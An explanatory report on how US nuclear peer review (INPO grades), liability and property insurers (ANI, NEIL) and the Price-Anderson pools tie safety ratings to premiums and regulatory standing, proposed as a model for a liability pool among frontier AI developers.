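# Linking peer safety ratings to liability premiums and regulatory standing: the nuclear precedent and a frontier AI pool

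## Nuclear insurance, peer review and the proposal to copy them for AI

In the United States, a federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), licenses nuclear power plants and enforces the law. A private body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), sends teams of specialists, some on loan from other utilities, to judge how well each company runs its plant. INPO's grade is a peer rating, meaning a grade for an operator's safety practice from a body that its own industry runs or staffs. The grades are confidential, but insurers see them. The utilities also belong to a liability pool, in which several companies jointly fund compensation for harm that any one of them causes. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) presents this combination as a precedent for the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

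### After Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania had what is still the largest nuclear accident in US history. President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, to investigate. The commission concluded that a company could obey every federal rule and still run an unsafe plant. It asked the NRC's proposed successor for strict standards and told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", with independent evaluations of management, procedures and quality assurance. It named the "recently created" INPO as a possible organization for this work.

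The President's Commission on the Three Mile Island Accident endorsed a plan for INPO that was already under way. William Lee, the first chairman of INPO's board, said at a public meeting in March 1980 that utility executives saw the need for such a body in April and May 1979, within weeks of the accident. The NRC published the transcript as *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980). Mattson (1979), who directed the NRC's Lessons Learned Task Force, listed the regulators and industry representatives who met on August 17 to discuss setting it up. Congress heard the commission's report only on October 31, according to the date on the hearing record, U.S. Congress' *Report of the President's Commission on the Three Mile Island Accident* (1979). INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) credits the commission with helping to influence the decision,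 which fits these dates if the influence came more from the commission's investigation than from its final report.

Explaining the motive, Lee told the commissioners that the industry had "equated safety with compliance with regulation" and had since learned that this was a mistake. He said the utilities now understood that they depended on one another, because an accident at one plant would threaten the future of them all. The tie between peer review and insurance dates from INPO's first months. Lee said the industry had just formed an insurance group, which he did not name, and that INPO was to certify which utilities were eligible for the group's cover for replacement power after an accident.

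### Four bodies, two for safety and two for insurance

INPO is a not-for-profit company whose members, the utilities, pay its dues and elect its board. It decides what counts as excellent operation, how far each plant falls short, and what the plant should fix. In 2007 its board consisted of twelve chief executives and two presidents of member companies. INPO started 1980 with a budget of $11 million and had 36 people by March. By 2007 its budget was $81.6 million. It now has 300 staff and about 60 more on loan from the industry, according to Jeff Place, an INPO executive vice president, in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026).

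INPO membership is voluntary, though every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs. INPO cannot revoke a licence, but if a member ignores its findings, it can take the matter to the company's chief executive, then to the board of directors, and can finally suspend the company's membership. Suspension would limit the utility's ability to buy insurance. By its own account, INPO had never suspended a member as of 2007, so nobody can say from experience how well this sanction works. There is more evidence about the lighter steps. Trout, drawing on the political scientist Joseph Rees's history of INPO, cites a case in which INPO brought about the dismissal of a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer by taking unheeded warnings to the company's board and to the NRC.

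INPO membership is voluntary, and *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several reactor start-ups are hesitating to join. Of nine companies in the Department of Energy's pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one took part in INPO's programme for suppliers. Most of the companies now exploring new reactors have never built one, so they have not seen the gains in reliability that established members credit to INPO.

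The NRC is a federal agency with statutory authority. It decides who may build and operate a reactor, inspects for compliance with its regulations, and sets the amount of insurance an operator must carry. INPO's objectives often go beyond those regulations. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process is far more intrusive than anything his own agency does. The two bodies keep their inspections separate, and the operator remains responsible for safety.

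American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) sells liability cover, which pays members of the public harmed by an accident. Ordinary insurance companies bear the risk, and the utilities are their customers. ANI says it was founded in 1956, when insurers pooled their resources because the new industry needed more cover than any of them could safely offer alone. It is the only pool that writes nuclear liability insurance in the United States, and it sets the terms for insuring each site.

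Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) covers the utilities' own losses: damage to the plant, decontamination and, according to the directory entry *Nuclear Electric Insurance*, some long interruptions of supply. It is a mutual, owned by its policyholders. AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, said in Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024) that NEIL underwrites essentially all property insurance for American nuclear utilities. The clean-up after the Three Mile Island accident cost about $973 million, more than thirteen times what the liability insurers paid out. The NRC afterwards began to require property insurance, now at least $1.06 billion for each site. NEIL decides whether a utility is insurable and requires its members to join INPO. Those members have instructed INPO to let NEIL read their evaluation reports.

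Both INPO and NEIL therefore belong to the companies they assess. An assessor that depends on its subjects for money may be too lenient with them. But this arrangement also has an advantage over an outside insurer, because NEIL pays for a ruined reactor with its members' money, so each member has a reason to want the others examined closely.

### The two layers of the Price-Anderson Act

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress has extended to the end of 2065, governs liability for nuclear accidents. It guarantees a fund for victims and, in exchange, caps what the industry can owe. The figures below come from the NRC's July 2025 backgrounder, *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

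The first layer is conventional insurance. The owner of each site buys $500 million of liability cover. The limit applies to the whole site, so two reactors on one site share it. In 2025, the average annual premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million.

The second layer is a retrospective premium, which pool members owe only after a large loss. If damages exceed $500 million, the operators of all the reactors in the scheme must contribute, wherever the accident happened. Each reactor's share is capped at about $158 million, so with 95 reactors taking part, the layer can raise about $15 billion. If that looks too small, a court can add a surcharge of up to 5 percent, which brings the whole fund to a little over $16 billion. Congress has committed itself to consider further relief beyond that.

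Suppose an accident causes $2 billion of damage to the public. The first layer pays $500 million, and the remaining $1.5 billion is divided among 95 reactors, or about $15.8 million each. A company with four reactors would owe about $63 million, even if it had no part in the accident.

A good safety record does not appear to reduce that bill. The NRC describes the charge as a prorated share with the same ceiling for every reactor, and mentions no adjustment for how well an operator runs its plant. INPO's dues were set in a similar way in 2007, based on the number of sites and units a member had. The most prominent example of shared nuclear liability is therefore a flat levy, so a model for contributions that vary with safety has to come from elsewhere in the nuclear system.

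The flat levy creates moral hazard, which means that people take less care when somebody else will bear the loss. In the example above, the reactor that had the accident contributes the same $15.8 million to the second layer as every other reactor, about one percent of the total. That contribution alone gives its operator little reason to spend money on prevention, but the operator could also lose the plant, its licence and years of revenue, which are stronger reasons. The levy has a greater effect on the other operators, who pay the remaining 99 percent and have no control over the plant that failed. It gives them a financial reason to inspect each other's plants.

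*The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report for the NRC to submit to Congress, describes how the government backed the industry while this system grew. In 1957 private insurers could offer only $60 million of cover, and the federal government promised another $500 million. Congress created the second layer in 1975. In November 1982, when the NRC licensed the eightieth large reactor, the industry's two layers together passed the original $560 million and the federal promise effectively lapsed for large plants. The industry needed 25 years, a public guarantee and dozens of contributors to build mutual liability on this scale.

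No American accident has come close to using the full second layer. Three Mile Island cost the liability insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, well below the first layer's limit at the time.

### Why insurers look at practice as well as claims

Nuclear insurers have nothing like the claims data that car insurers use to set prices. A car insurer has millions of policies and a steady supply of accidents, so it can compare drivers of different ages or towns and charge each group roughly what that group costs. From 1957 to the end of 2018, as Arceneaux and colleagues report, ANI received claims for 243 alleged incidents, about four a year, and paid out some $522 million. Three Mile Island accounts for about a seventh of that money. Past accidents also give little idea of how large the next one will be. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan caused more than $200 billion in damage,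 while the clean-up at Three Mile Island cost less than half a percent of that.

An insurer can learn little about the risk at one plant from its clean record. Suppose an accident would cost $10 billion. If its chance at a given plant is 1 in 10,000 each year, an annual premium that just covers the expected loss is $1 million. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the premium should be $10 million. Yet the safer plant has a 99 percent chance of going sixty years without such an accident, and the more dangerous plant has a 94 percent chance. Experience across the whole fleet is better evidence of the average risk, but an insurer that wants to charge one member more than another needs to know which plants are worse than average, and the accident record provides almost no evidence of that.

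Insurers send engineers to inspect equipment and check whether the operator maintains its pumps, trains its staff and corrects its mistakes. They also model how an accident could unfold. According to Camacho, insurers use INPO's best practices as a key reference when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what premium. The method assumes that good practice leads to fewer accidents. This is plausible but hard to confirm because nuclear accidents are rare, which is also why insurers need the method. Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, presents evidence of a relationship between nuclear premiums and measures of plant safety. This could arise because insurance makes operators more careful, or because insurers charge careful operators less.

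### The proposal for AI

Under the AI proposal, a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, would fund a common pool to compensate the victims of a catastrophe caused by any one of their systems. Each would pay more or less according to a rating of its safety practice, an adjustment that the shared layer of nuclear insurance lacks. Trout provides much of the groundwork. He would make developers liable for catastrophic events without proof of fault, cap that liability, shield other parties from it, and require developers to insure against it. He suggests that they might insure themselves through a mutual, and points to NEIL and INPO as examples. He does not propose scaling contributions to peer ratings. His case rests on theory and the nuclear analogy, and he was recommending legislation, not describing an existing fund.

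A pool of AI developers would have far fewer members than the nuclear one, which would weaken moral hazard but make large sums harder to raise. Among five equal members, a careless developer would bear a fifth of any shared loss, whereas a nuclear operator bears about one percent for each reactor. But five members paying the nuclear maximum of $158 million would raise only $790 million. To match the $15 billion of the nuclear second layer, each would have to promise $3 billion. Trout suggests that raising a cap on liability would probably lead to little extra care once the cap was well above $200 billion. To cover $200 billion, a pool of five would need $40 billion from each member.

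## How INPO grades a plant and why the grade is confidential

A liability pool that charges members according to their safety practice needs someone to grade that practice. INPO has graded nuclear plants since the 1980s, and it shares some parts of the results much more widely than others.

### One evaluation, step by step

After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling looked at INPO as a possible model for oil companies. The commission's chapter *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) describes how INPO evaluated a plant at the time. The team had about 20 members. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, and a third were utility employees on loan to INPO for 18 to 24 months. The rest were peers who joined for that one inspection and had to come from a different utility. Each inspector took part in four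 or five inspections a year, so they could compare the plant with others they had seen recently.

The work took five to six weeks. The plant sent data in advance, and the team spent two weeks analysing them. The team then spent two weeks on site, about a week reviewing its findings and writing the report, and sometimes another week going through the result with INPO's president. On site, the team watched people work, including operators handling simulated emergencies and, when the timing allowed, a start-up, shutdown or other major operation.

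The team compares what it sees with INPO's "performance objectives and criteria", which INPO writes with the industry's help. They now cover 15 areas, according to INPO's chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Some areas match departments, such as maintenance, chemistry and fire protection, while others cut across them, such as equipment reliability and leadership quality. In 2007, INPO described the objectives as broad and difficult for a plant to meet consistently. INPO also discourages box-ticking, and its reports are not checklists, so a lot is left to the evaluators' judgment.

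The written report lists strengths and "areas for improvement". The utility answers each criticism with a specific commitment, INPO includes the answers in the final report, and the next team checks whether the fixes worked.

The grade came later than the reports. For its 1983 workshop for chief executives, INPO prepared indicators for each plant, including an overall assessment based on the evaluations and the judgment of team managers and senior staff. With the board's approval, INPO began making this assessment after every evaluation and sharing it privately with the chief executive at the exit meeting. The assessment eventually became a number from 1 to 5, which reflects expert opinion of the whole plant rather than a total of points for separate findings. A 1 means excellent, and a 5 means that the margin of nuclear safety is substantially reduced. According to INPO's 2007 account, plants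 with a 1 or 2 typically have strong, self-critical leaders and very reliable equipment. At plants with a 3 or 4, leaders may set low standards, equipment problems may be widespread, and staff may lack basic knowledge in several areas.

Most plants get good grades. Around 2010, according to *Changing Business as Usual*, about 40 percent of sites had a 1, the top grade, another 40 to 50 percent had a 2, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or 4. With 66 sites in the country, that meant about 26 had a 1 and seven to ten had a 3 or 4. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. In practice, the five-step scale mostly separated excellent plants from very good ones, which limits its use for charging each plant a different price.

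### Fewer visits, more data

INPO evaluated each plant about once every 17 months in 1991, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by the audit office of the US Congress. INPO now evaluates each plant about once every two years.

The visits have also changed. Full reviews now follow the programme of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), whose Atlanta centre INPO runs, and have traditionally used teams of 18 to 25 people. Midway between full reviews, INPO makes a smaller "continuum site visit" with a basic team of four, including one host peer from the industry. INPO may add others depending on how well the plant is performing. The smaller visit still ends with a grade from 1 to 5 and an exit meeting with the chief executive.

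Since 2014, INPO staff have used data to follow each plant's performance continuously between visits. Each monitoring leader covers about six plants, and plant managers receive a summary twice a quarter. INPO also sorts plants into three levels of attention, called Monitoring, Augmented Monitoring and Full Monitoring. INPO says in the NRC report that it wanted to concentrate on the plants most likely to decline and reduce the burden on consistently strong ones. This is a sensible use of limited staff, as long as the data reveal trouble at a strong plant before the next full team arrives.

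### The chief executives' session

Once a year, the heads of all the utilities learn one another's grades. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, quote a chief executive's description of this meeting from Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). INPO's president at the time, Zack Pate, gathered the executives and showed slides of the latest grades, with each utility's name. The executives with a 1 came first and received praise and a plaque. Those with a 2 were also pleased, and those with a 3 sat passively. The executives with 4s and 5s came last, and after a frank discussion of their problems they felt "rather uneasy to say the least". The chief executive called the method "management by embarrassment" and thought it worked because people who had fought their way to the top of a large company could not bear to look like poor performers in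 front of their peers.

The session worked in much the same way around 2010, when 26 chief executives attended. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot, and colleagues might then offer to lend the plant staff. At a dinner for everyone at the conference, INPO announced only the plants with a 1, an honour that a former chief nuclear officer compared to an Academy Award.

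Taylor and Wolak consider the embarrassment very effective, and they report general agreement that the involvement of chief executives is the main reason for INPO's success. They also credit standard operating procedures, mergers that left fewer companies running the plants, and changes in electricity pricing that rewarded plants for running reliably. Because all of these affected the same plants over the same decades, it is hard to say how much of the industry's improvement came from this one meeting.

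### Circulation and frankness

INPO originally sent its evaluation reports to the whole industry to shame poor performers. Rees read dozens of them and found them restrained and diplomatic. INPO's evaluators "were pulling their punches", he wrote, because the chief executives were nervous about the risks of such reports. INPO then changed its policy and sent each report only to the company that owned the plant, including its chief executive.

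James Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, later said that restricting the reports' circulation had led to more open and candid discussion of problems. Taylor and Wolak take the remark from his testimony to the oil spill commission on August 25, 2010. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reported that he appeared there alongside Pate. Rees's reading is good evidence that wide circulation went together with soft wording. The evidence that restriction fixed the problem is weaker, because it comes from the head of the organization that wrote the reports, and outsiders cannot compare the earlier reports with the later ones, which are confidential.

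INPO officials gave GAO several reasons in 1991 for keeping the reports from the public. If the reports were published, they said, utilities and their employees would be less open, so INPO would learn less at the plant under review and at others. A company that had to answer to the public would become defensive and might aim to meet legal requirements rather than exceed them. Publication would also make INPO look like a regulator. Because INPO measures plants against a standard of excellence, even a good plant's report lists shortcomings, which a newspaper or an opposing lawyer could easily present as proof of danger.

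Any assessor faces the same trade-off. A report with more readers puts more pressure on a bad operator, teaches more people and lets outsiders check the assessor's work. But a wider readership also makes each frank sentence riskier for the evaluator who writes it and the employee who supplied the facts. Even a single reader can make people cautious if that reader has power over money. NEIL sees the grades and charges less for sites with better ones, so if INPO's evaluations are frank, they are frank despite having financial consequences.

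INPO deals with this by giving different information to different people:

| Information | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Evaluators' hunches about problems that may be developing | The company's chief executive, often in person at the exit meeting |
| The full written report | The plant's owner; NEIL and the NRC's inspectors can also read it |
| The grade | The plant's owner, the other chief executives at the annual session, and NEIL |
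| The names of plants with a 1 | Everyone at the annual conference dinner |
| Lessons useful to other plants | All INPO members, after INPO removes the plant's name |

INPO shares the numerical grade, which creates the pressure, with every chief executive. It shares the details that an employee might hesitate to reveal with far fewer people outside the plant. People who live near a reactor see neither the grade nor the details, so they have to trust that INPO grades honestly.

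### Peach Bottom

The case that made INPO's reputation took more than three years. In December 1984 its inspectors began reporting serious safety problems at Peach Bottom, a plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. Some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO found that managers were unwilling to enforce standards, that headquarters gave too little support for change, and that long-standing company habits stood in the way. A second evaluation a year later again found serious problems.

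INPO's president then wrote a stern letter to Philadelphia Electric's chief executive and met privately with him and his colleagues. The next evaluation still found many problems. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down, which *Changing Business as Usual* attributes to INPO's concerns. When the company submitted a restart plan, INPO convened an industry panel, which condemned the plan as seriously flawed and harshly criticized senior management. In 1988 the company's board pushed its top managers into what Taylor and Wolak call "early retirement". These are almost certainly the dismissals that Trout describes. The new managers carried out INPO's reforms, and safety and reliability improved.

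People in the industry took Peach Bottom as proof that INPO had power. It also shows the limits of the private steps, since repeated bad evaluations, a letter and a meeting with the chief executive all failed to sway a determined management. The managers lost their jobs only after the NRC had closed the plant and the company needed approval to earn money from it again. Taylor and Wolak omit the shutdown, which makes peer pressure look more powerful on its own than it was.

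### What INPO can do to a member

INPO has no legal power to close a reactor. *Changing Business as Usual* says that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but INPO would have to persuade the owner or involve the NRC. INPO has pressed owners to shut plants, delay start-ups and replace managers on several occasions.

INPO exerts most of its power through the company's own leadership. Short of suspending a member, it can place a plant in "Special Focus", its most intensive category, and require a recovery programme. It has also had utilities appear before INPO's board. It has one further source of pressure outside the company: if INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the utility does not report it, INPO must make sure the NRC is told.

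### A board of the people it grades

INPO's founders considered appointing directors from outside the nuclear industry to make the new body independent. Taylor and Wolak report that the founders dropped the idea because of the argument that utilities would not see such a board as legitimate, which would make INPO less effective. This argument makes sense because an organization without legal powers depends on its members' consent, and a chief executive can dismiss criticism from a professor more easily than criticism from the head of another utility.

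INPO is at greater risk of being lenient because the utilities that pay for it also choose its president and approve its budget through the board. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, has questioned whether industry funding compromises INPO's impartiality and has accused it of inspecting some plants with too little rigour. INPO has an advisory council of 10 to 15 people from outside the industry, including scientists, educators and business executives, but it can only give advice. INPO does not publicly campaign or lobby for nuclear power, since this could damage its credibility as a judge.

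The way the industry handles training weakens the argument from legitimacy. INPO staff examine each plant's training programmes, but a separate National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether to accredit them, and it can put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. According to INPO, each sitting board in 2007 had five members, at most two of whom could represent utilities. The others came from universities and colleges, from training in other industries, or from a list of NRC nominees. Utilities accepted this outside majority's decisions on whether their operators' training was good enough, although that is a narrower question than whether their chief executives were running a plant well.

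## How nuclear insurers turn safety assessments into premiums

A nuclear plant's two main insurers learn about its safety in different ways. ANI, the liability insurer, sends its own engineers to the plant and sets its own rating. NEIL, the property insurer, also employs engineers, but it reads INPO's grade and refers to INPO in its contracts. NEIL therefore offers clearer evidence of how a peer rating can change what a utility pays.

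### ANI's liability rate

ANI's rate starts with the reactor's type, use, size, location and containment (the sealed structure meant to hold in radioactive material in an accident). These features affect how much harm an accident could do to other people. A small research reactor holds far less radioactive material than a power reactor, and a site near a city has more potential claimants than a remote one. An operator can do little to change these features once it has built the plant.

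How a company runs its plant affects its premium through the Engineering Rating Factor, which engineers at American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) set after inspecting the site. The factor works like a relativity, a number by which an insurer multiplies a base premium to reflect how risky it judges a member to be. According to ANI's *Engineering for Safety*, the engineers follow a facility through design, construction and operation. They gather information for underwriting and rating, recommend ways to make losses rarer or smaller, and help investigate claims.

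American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) also lists workers' radiation protection and the plant's effluent and environmental programmes among the subjects its engineers cover. These matter more to a liability insurer than to a company that insures turbines. Even without an accident, a worker may claim that years of exposure caused an illness, or neighbours may find radioactive water in a well. A plant that runs reliably can therefore still face liability claims, which is one reason for ANI to make its own assessment.

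The sums at stake are modest. The average premium for a one-reactor site is about $1.1 million a year. If, for illustration, the best factor cut that by 20 percent and the worst raised it by 20 percent, the best plant would pay $880,000 and the worst $1.32 million. The $440,000 difference might pay for two experienced engineers but would not cover a major repair.

### ANI's factor beside NRC and INPO measures

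If ANI's engineers judge plants well, their factor should broadly agree with other inspectors' findings. John Gudgel's dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), examines how the factor correlates with NRC findings and an INPO index. His other two cases are environmental pollution and cybersecurity in health care, and he concludes that insurance can improve the safety of companies that work with new technologies.

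A correlation with the INPO index would not show that ANI uses INPO's grade, because inspectors working independently will tend to mark down the same badly run plants. The index, which measures plant performance, is also different from the 1-to-5 grade.

ANI describes its inspections as independent of those by the NRC and INPO, but it keeps in touch with both to avoid repeating their work. Some agreement between the measures could therefore come from shared information. In that case, ANI's factor would add less independent evidence about a plant than if the three had assessed it separately.

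It is harder still to show that the premium made any plant safer, because a plant that was already well run may earn a better factor. A stronger test would follow plants after ANI changed their factor and compare them with similar plants whose factor stayed the same. Even then, the effect of the premium would be hard to isolate, because the country has only a few dozen sites and reforms by INPO and the NRC affect all of them.

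### INPO in a NEIL policy

A NEIL policy for the South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant, makes the link to INPO explicit. Clark (2015), in *Errata- Nuclear Insurance Protection*, sent the NRC a copy for the plant's operator. The operator paid a premium of $4,785,000 for the year beginning April 1, 2014. The policy covered up to $1.5 billion per accident, with a deductible of $2.5 million for an ordinary loss.

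Under one clause, if INPO puts the plant in category 5, the lowest grade, the operator must tell NEIL within seven days and pay an additional premium within 20 business days of NEIL's demand. Both duties are conditions of the insurance, so an operator that hid the rating could lose its claim on the $1.5 billion.

Another clause supports NEIL's requirement that operators belong to INPO. If INPO suspends or cancels an operator's membership, the operator has five business days to tell NEIL. If neither the operator nor anybody else tells NEIL in that time, the policy ends automatically. An operator that reports promptly does not lose its insurance under this clause, but NEIL's board can cancel any policy on 60 days' notice. Under both clauses, an operator risks more by hiding bad news than by reporting it, which makes sense for an insurer that relies on somebody else's assessment.

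An earlier policy for the plant (NEIL, 2006) contained almost the same category 5 clause. No plant was rated 5 between the late 1980s and about 2010, so the clause had no recent case to apply to. It is good evidence that NEIL is willing to charge for a bad peer rating, but it does not show how the price differs between a 1 and a 3.

NEIL would account for that difference earlier, when it calculates the basic premium. It calculates this premium using a manual called *Procedures and Schedules for the Rating of Nuclear Generating Stations*, and NEIL's board must approve any revision. The policy refers to the manual but doesn't include its rates, and the category 5 clause doesn't state the amount of the surcharge.

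The change in premium over time does not reveal the effect of a grade either. The South Texas premium was $1,963,000 in 2006 and had more than doubled by 2014. But the 2006 policy excluded floods and earthquakes unless NEIL added them by endorsement, while the 2014 policy covered both. Because the coverage changed, the higher price does not show that NEIL had lowered its assessment of the plant.

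### Charges for specific failings

NEIL also sets its own safety requirements. In 2006 it could ask an operator to take a dangerous machine out of service, or to correct poor maintenance or inadequate staff qualifications. If the operator refused, NEIL could suspend cover for the resulting damage. By 2014 it had added the less drastic option of charging more until the operator fixed the problem.

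The additional charge depends on NEIL's "Loss Control Standards", which include minimum requirements that a plant must meet to be insurable. When NEIL learns that a plant does not meet one, it can send the operator a letter stating the increase in its premium, its deductible, or both, using amounts from NEIL's rating manual. Unless the letter gives another date, the increase begins on the 31st day, so the operator has about a month to fix the problem.

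The operator can ask for an exception, and NEIL does not apply the increase while it considers the request. If NEIL refuses, it backdates the increase, even if an accident has happened in the meantime, so an operator gains nothing by appealing to delay the increase. Once the operator complies and NEIL removes the charge, NEIL refunds the unused part of the additional premium.

In more serious cases, NEIL can suspend cover for the affected property. It can do so immediately if an operator ignores a request to deal with a dangerous condition. The operator can still recover its loss if it proves that the damage was unrelated to the failing.

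An operator that incurs one of these charges knows which requirement it has broken, what the failure costs and when the charge will end. A utility cannot tell from an INPO grade of 3 which single improvement would lower its premium, but the grade covers matters that are hard to turn into specific requirements, such as the quality of a plant's leaders.

An operator that disputes a charge can have NEIL submit the case to "senior peer review", normally by five employees of other member companies. They give a non-binding written opinion, after which the dispute can go to binding arbitration. An operator's peers can therefore influence the price of its insurance through both INPO's evaluation and this panel.

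### One premium worked through

A NEIL member may also owe a retrospective premium, as in the second layer of the Price-Anderson Act, but the amount varies by member. If NEIL needs more money to pay for losses, its board sets a multiple of up to ten, and each member pays that multiple of its own annual premium, including any surcharge for breaking the Loss Control Standards. A member whose annual premium is lower because NEIL considers its plant safer will therefore also owe less after another member's accident.

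This is the closest nuclear precedent for a pool in which contributions vary with safety. The table applies it to the South Texas policy, using an invented surcharge and multiple.

| Item | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Annual premium, 2014 | $4,785,000 | Real |
| Surcharge of 10 percent for breaking a requirement | $478,500 a year | Illustrative |
| Surcharge if the operator fixes the problem after six months | $239,250 | Illustrative |
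| Retrospective premium at a multiple of 2.5, without the surcharge | $11,962,500 | Real premium, illustrative multiple |
| Retrospective premium at a multiple of 2.5, with the full surcharge | $13,158,750 | Illustrative |
| Maximum retrospective premium | $47,850,000 | Real |

With the full surcharge, the operator would owe about $1.2 million more after the loss, on top of the surcharge itself. In the largest disasters, the surcharge would not change the amount owed after the loss, because the policy fixes the maximum in dollars. At a multiple of ten, the operator would owe $47.85 million with or without it. It is also unclear whether the additional premium for an INPO grade of 5 would count in this calculation, since the policy's definition mentions only surcharges under the Loss Control Standards.

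NEIL takes steps to make sure that members can pay. It requires an investment-grade credit rating or collateral, according to AM Best. Its board can also demand a guarantee, a letter of credit or a cash deposit. A member that leaves remains liable for up to six years after the policy year, and longer if NEIL has already demanded payment. A member also remains liable if NEIL suspends its cover, which NEIL can do as soon as the NRC orders a reactor to shut down. An operator could therefore have to help pay for damage at another plant while having no insurance for its own.

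AM Best also reported that NEIL had never called for a retrospective premium. The arrangement shows that nuclear companies will sign a contract to pay unequal shares, but not how they would respond if NEIL called for payment.

### What a good grade could be worth

The South Texas policy does not state a discount for a good INPO grade, but the premium limits how large the saving could plausibly be. If the $4,785,000 premium included a 10 percent discount for the grade, the operator saved about $532,000 a year. If it included a 50 percent discount, which would be extreme for one factor among several, the operator saved $4,785,000 a year. A reasonable range for the saving on this policy is therefore zero to about $5 million a year for the two reactors together.

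The operator's total saving could have been higher, because it also bought excess property cover under a second policy. But NEIL pays distributions to its policyholders, which can bring the net cost of insurance below the stated premium. AM Best counts the ability to suspend these distributions as one of NEIL's financial strengths.

Even the largest discount in the range, $5 million, is small compared with the cost of a shutdown. For example, a 1,250-megawatt reactor that sells its electricity for $35 per megawatt-hour would earn about $1.05 million a day, so it would lose more than $5 million in revenue in five days and about $31.5 million in a month. Senior managers can also lose their jobs, as they did at Peach Bottom.

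Deductibles can matter as much as premiums. *Review of Nuclear Property, Liability and Accidental Outage Insurance* (Blatchford, 2024) listed a basic NEIL deductible of $5 million for the Nebraska Public Power District, which owns a nuclear plant. A single accident could therefore cost the utility as much as the largest discount would save it in a year, not counting lost revenue.

NEIL's greatest power over an operator is probably its ability to refuse or suspend insurance. Property cover is compulsory and NEIL writes nearly all of it, so an operator that NEIL rejected would have few other insurers to turn to. Blatchford's utility bought $2.1 billion of cover, about twice the legal minimum, and a European mutual took only a small share. Even some of the ordinary insurers behind American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) depend on NEIL's judgment, because ANI runs a pool that reinsures NEIL's domestic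 property risks.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) offers a theory that helps explain why this structure might work. Insurance creates moral hazard, so it reduces harm only if the insurer's own efforts outweigh that effect. The insurer can leave part of each loss with the customer, set individual premiums, monitor behaviour, and refuse cover to customers who ignore its standards, all of which NEIL's contract allows.

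Competition can undermine these efforts if insurers underprice coverage to win customers. NEIL faces little such pressure because utilities can hardly switch to a less demanding insurer. Trout argues that a specialized monopoly, ideally a mutual, would also suit a few major AI developers. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research.

### What premiums imply about the accident rate

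A 1981 study worked backwards from nuclear insurers' premiums to estimate how often reactors have serious accidents. It inferred about one in 400 reactor-years, where a reactor-year means one reactor running for one year. The official *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 had estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Insurers therefore seemed to be charging as if a serious accident were 50 times more likely than the official experts believed.

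The basic method is to divide the premium by the loss it covers, which gives an implied accident rate. ANI's average premium is $1.1 million for $500 million of cover. If that premium exactly matched the expected loss, and every serious accident used up the whole $500 million, it would imply one accident in about 455 years of operation.

Both assumptions are doubtful, and correcting them moves the implied accident rate in opposite directions. Part of the premium pays for inspections, staff, smaller claims and the capital insurers must hold against a disaster. If only half the premium covered serious accidents, the implied rate would fall to about 1 in 909. But a serious accident may cost the insurer far less than its limit. If the $71 million bill from Three Mile Island were the typical loss, the full premium would imply an accident every 65 years.

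After Three Mile Island, the insurers' implied estimate of risk at first looked more realistic than the official study's. If American power reactors had accumulated about 450 reactor-years by March 1979, the chance of at least one core melt in that time was about 2 percent at the official rate and about two in three at the rate inferred from premiums.

The American record since 1981, however, fits a rate of one serious accident per 20,000 reactor-years better than one per 400. An average of about 95 reactors over 45 years gives roughly 4,300 reactor-years. At the higher rate, we would expect ten or eleven serious accidents in that time, and at the lower rate about 0.2. No American power reactor has had another accident on the scale of Three Mile Island.

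The worldwide record falls between the two estimates. Accidents destroyed one reactor core at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. Including Three Mile Island, that makes five badly damaged cores in very roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. This rate is a tenth of the 1981 estimate and five times the official one. But the three Fukushima reactors failed in the same disaster, so they are not three independent tests.

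The insurers may have judged the plants of 1981 correctly, in which case later reforms made American reactors much safer. They may also have charged extra because they did not know the risk and stood to lose heavily if they underestimated it. The premiums fit both explanations. For the same reason, if one plant pays 10 percent less than another of the same size, the insurer evidently prefers it, but its chance of an accident may not be 10 percent lower.

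## How good safety assessments earn lighter regulation from the NRC and OSHA

An operator with a good safety assessment may also gain better regulatory standing, which covers how often the regulator inspects it, what the regulator presumes about it, and what it may do without further review. Earned relief means lighter inspection or duties granted because of a good assessment. The NRC and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that enforces workplace safety law, both grant some earned relief.

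### How far the NRC relied on INPO

Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Camacho that the NRC "has delegated some of its regulatory authority, so to speak, to INPO". According to Nuclear Engineering International, Nieh had been working at INPO on loan for more than a year when he was confirmed to the NRC.

In 1991, however, GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. Two members of Congress had asked whether the NRC was substituting the evaluations for its own work, and GAO searched the NRC's files and interviewed officials at both bodies.

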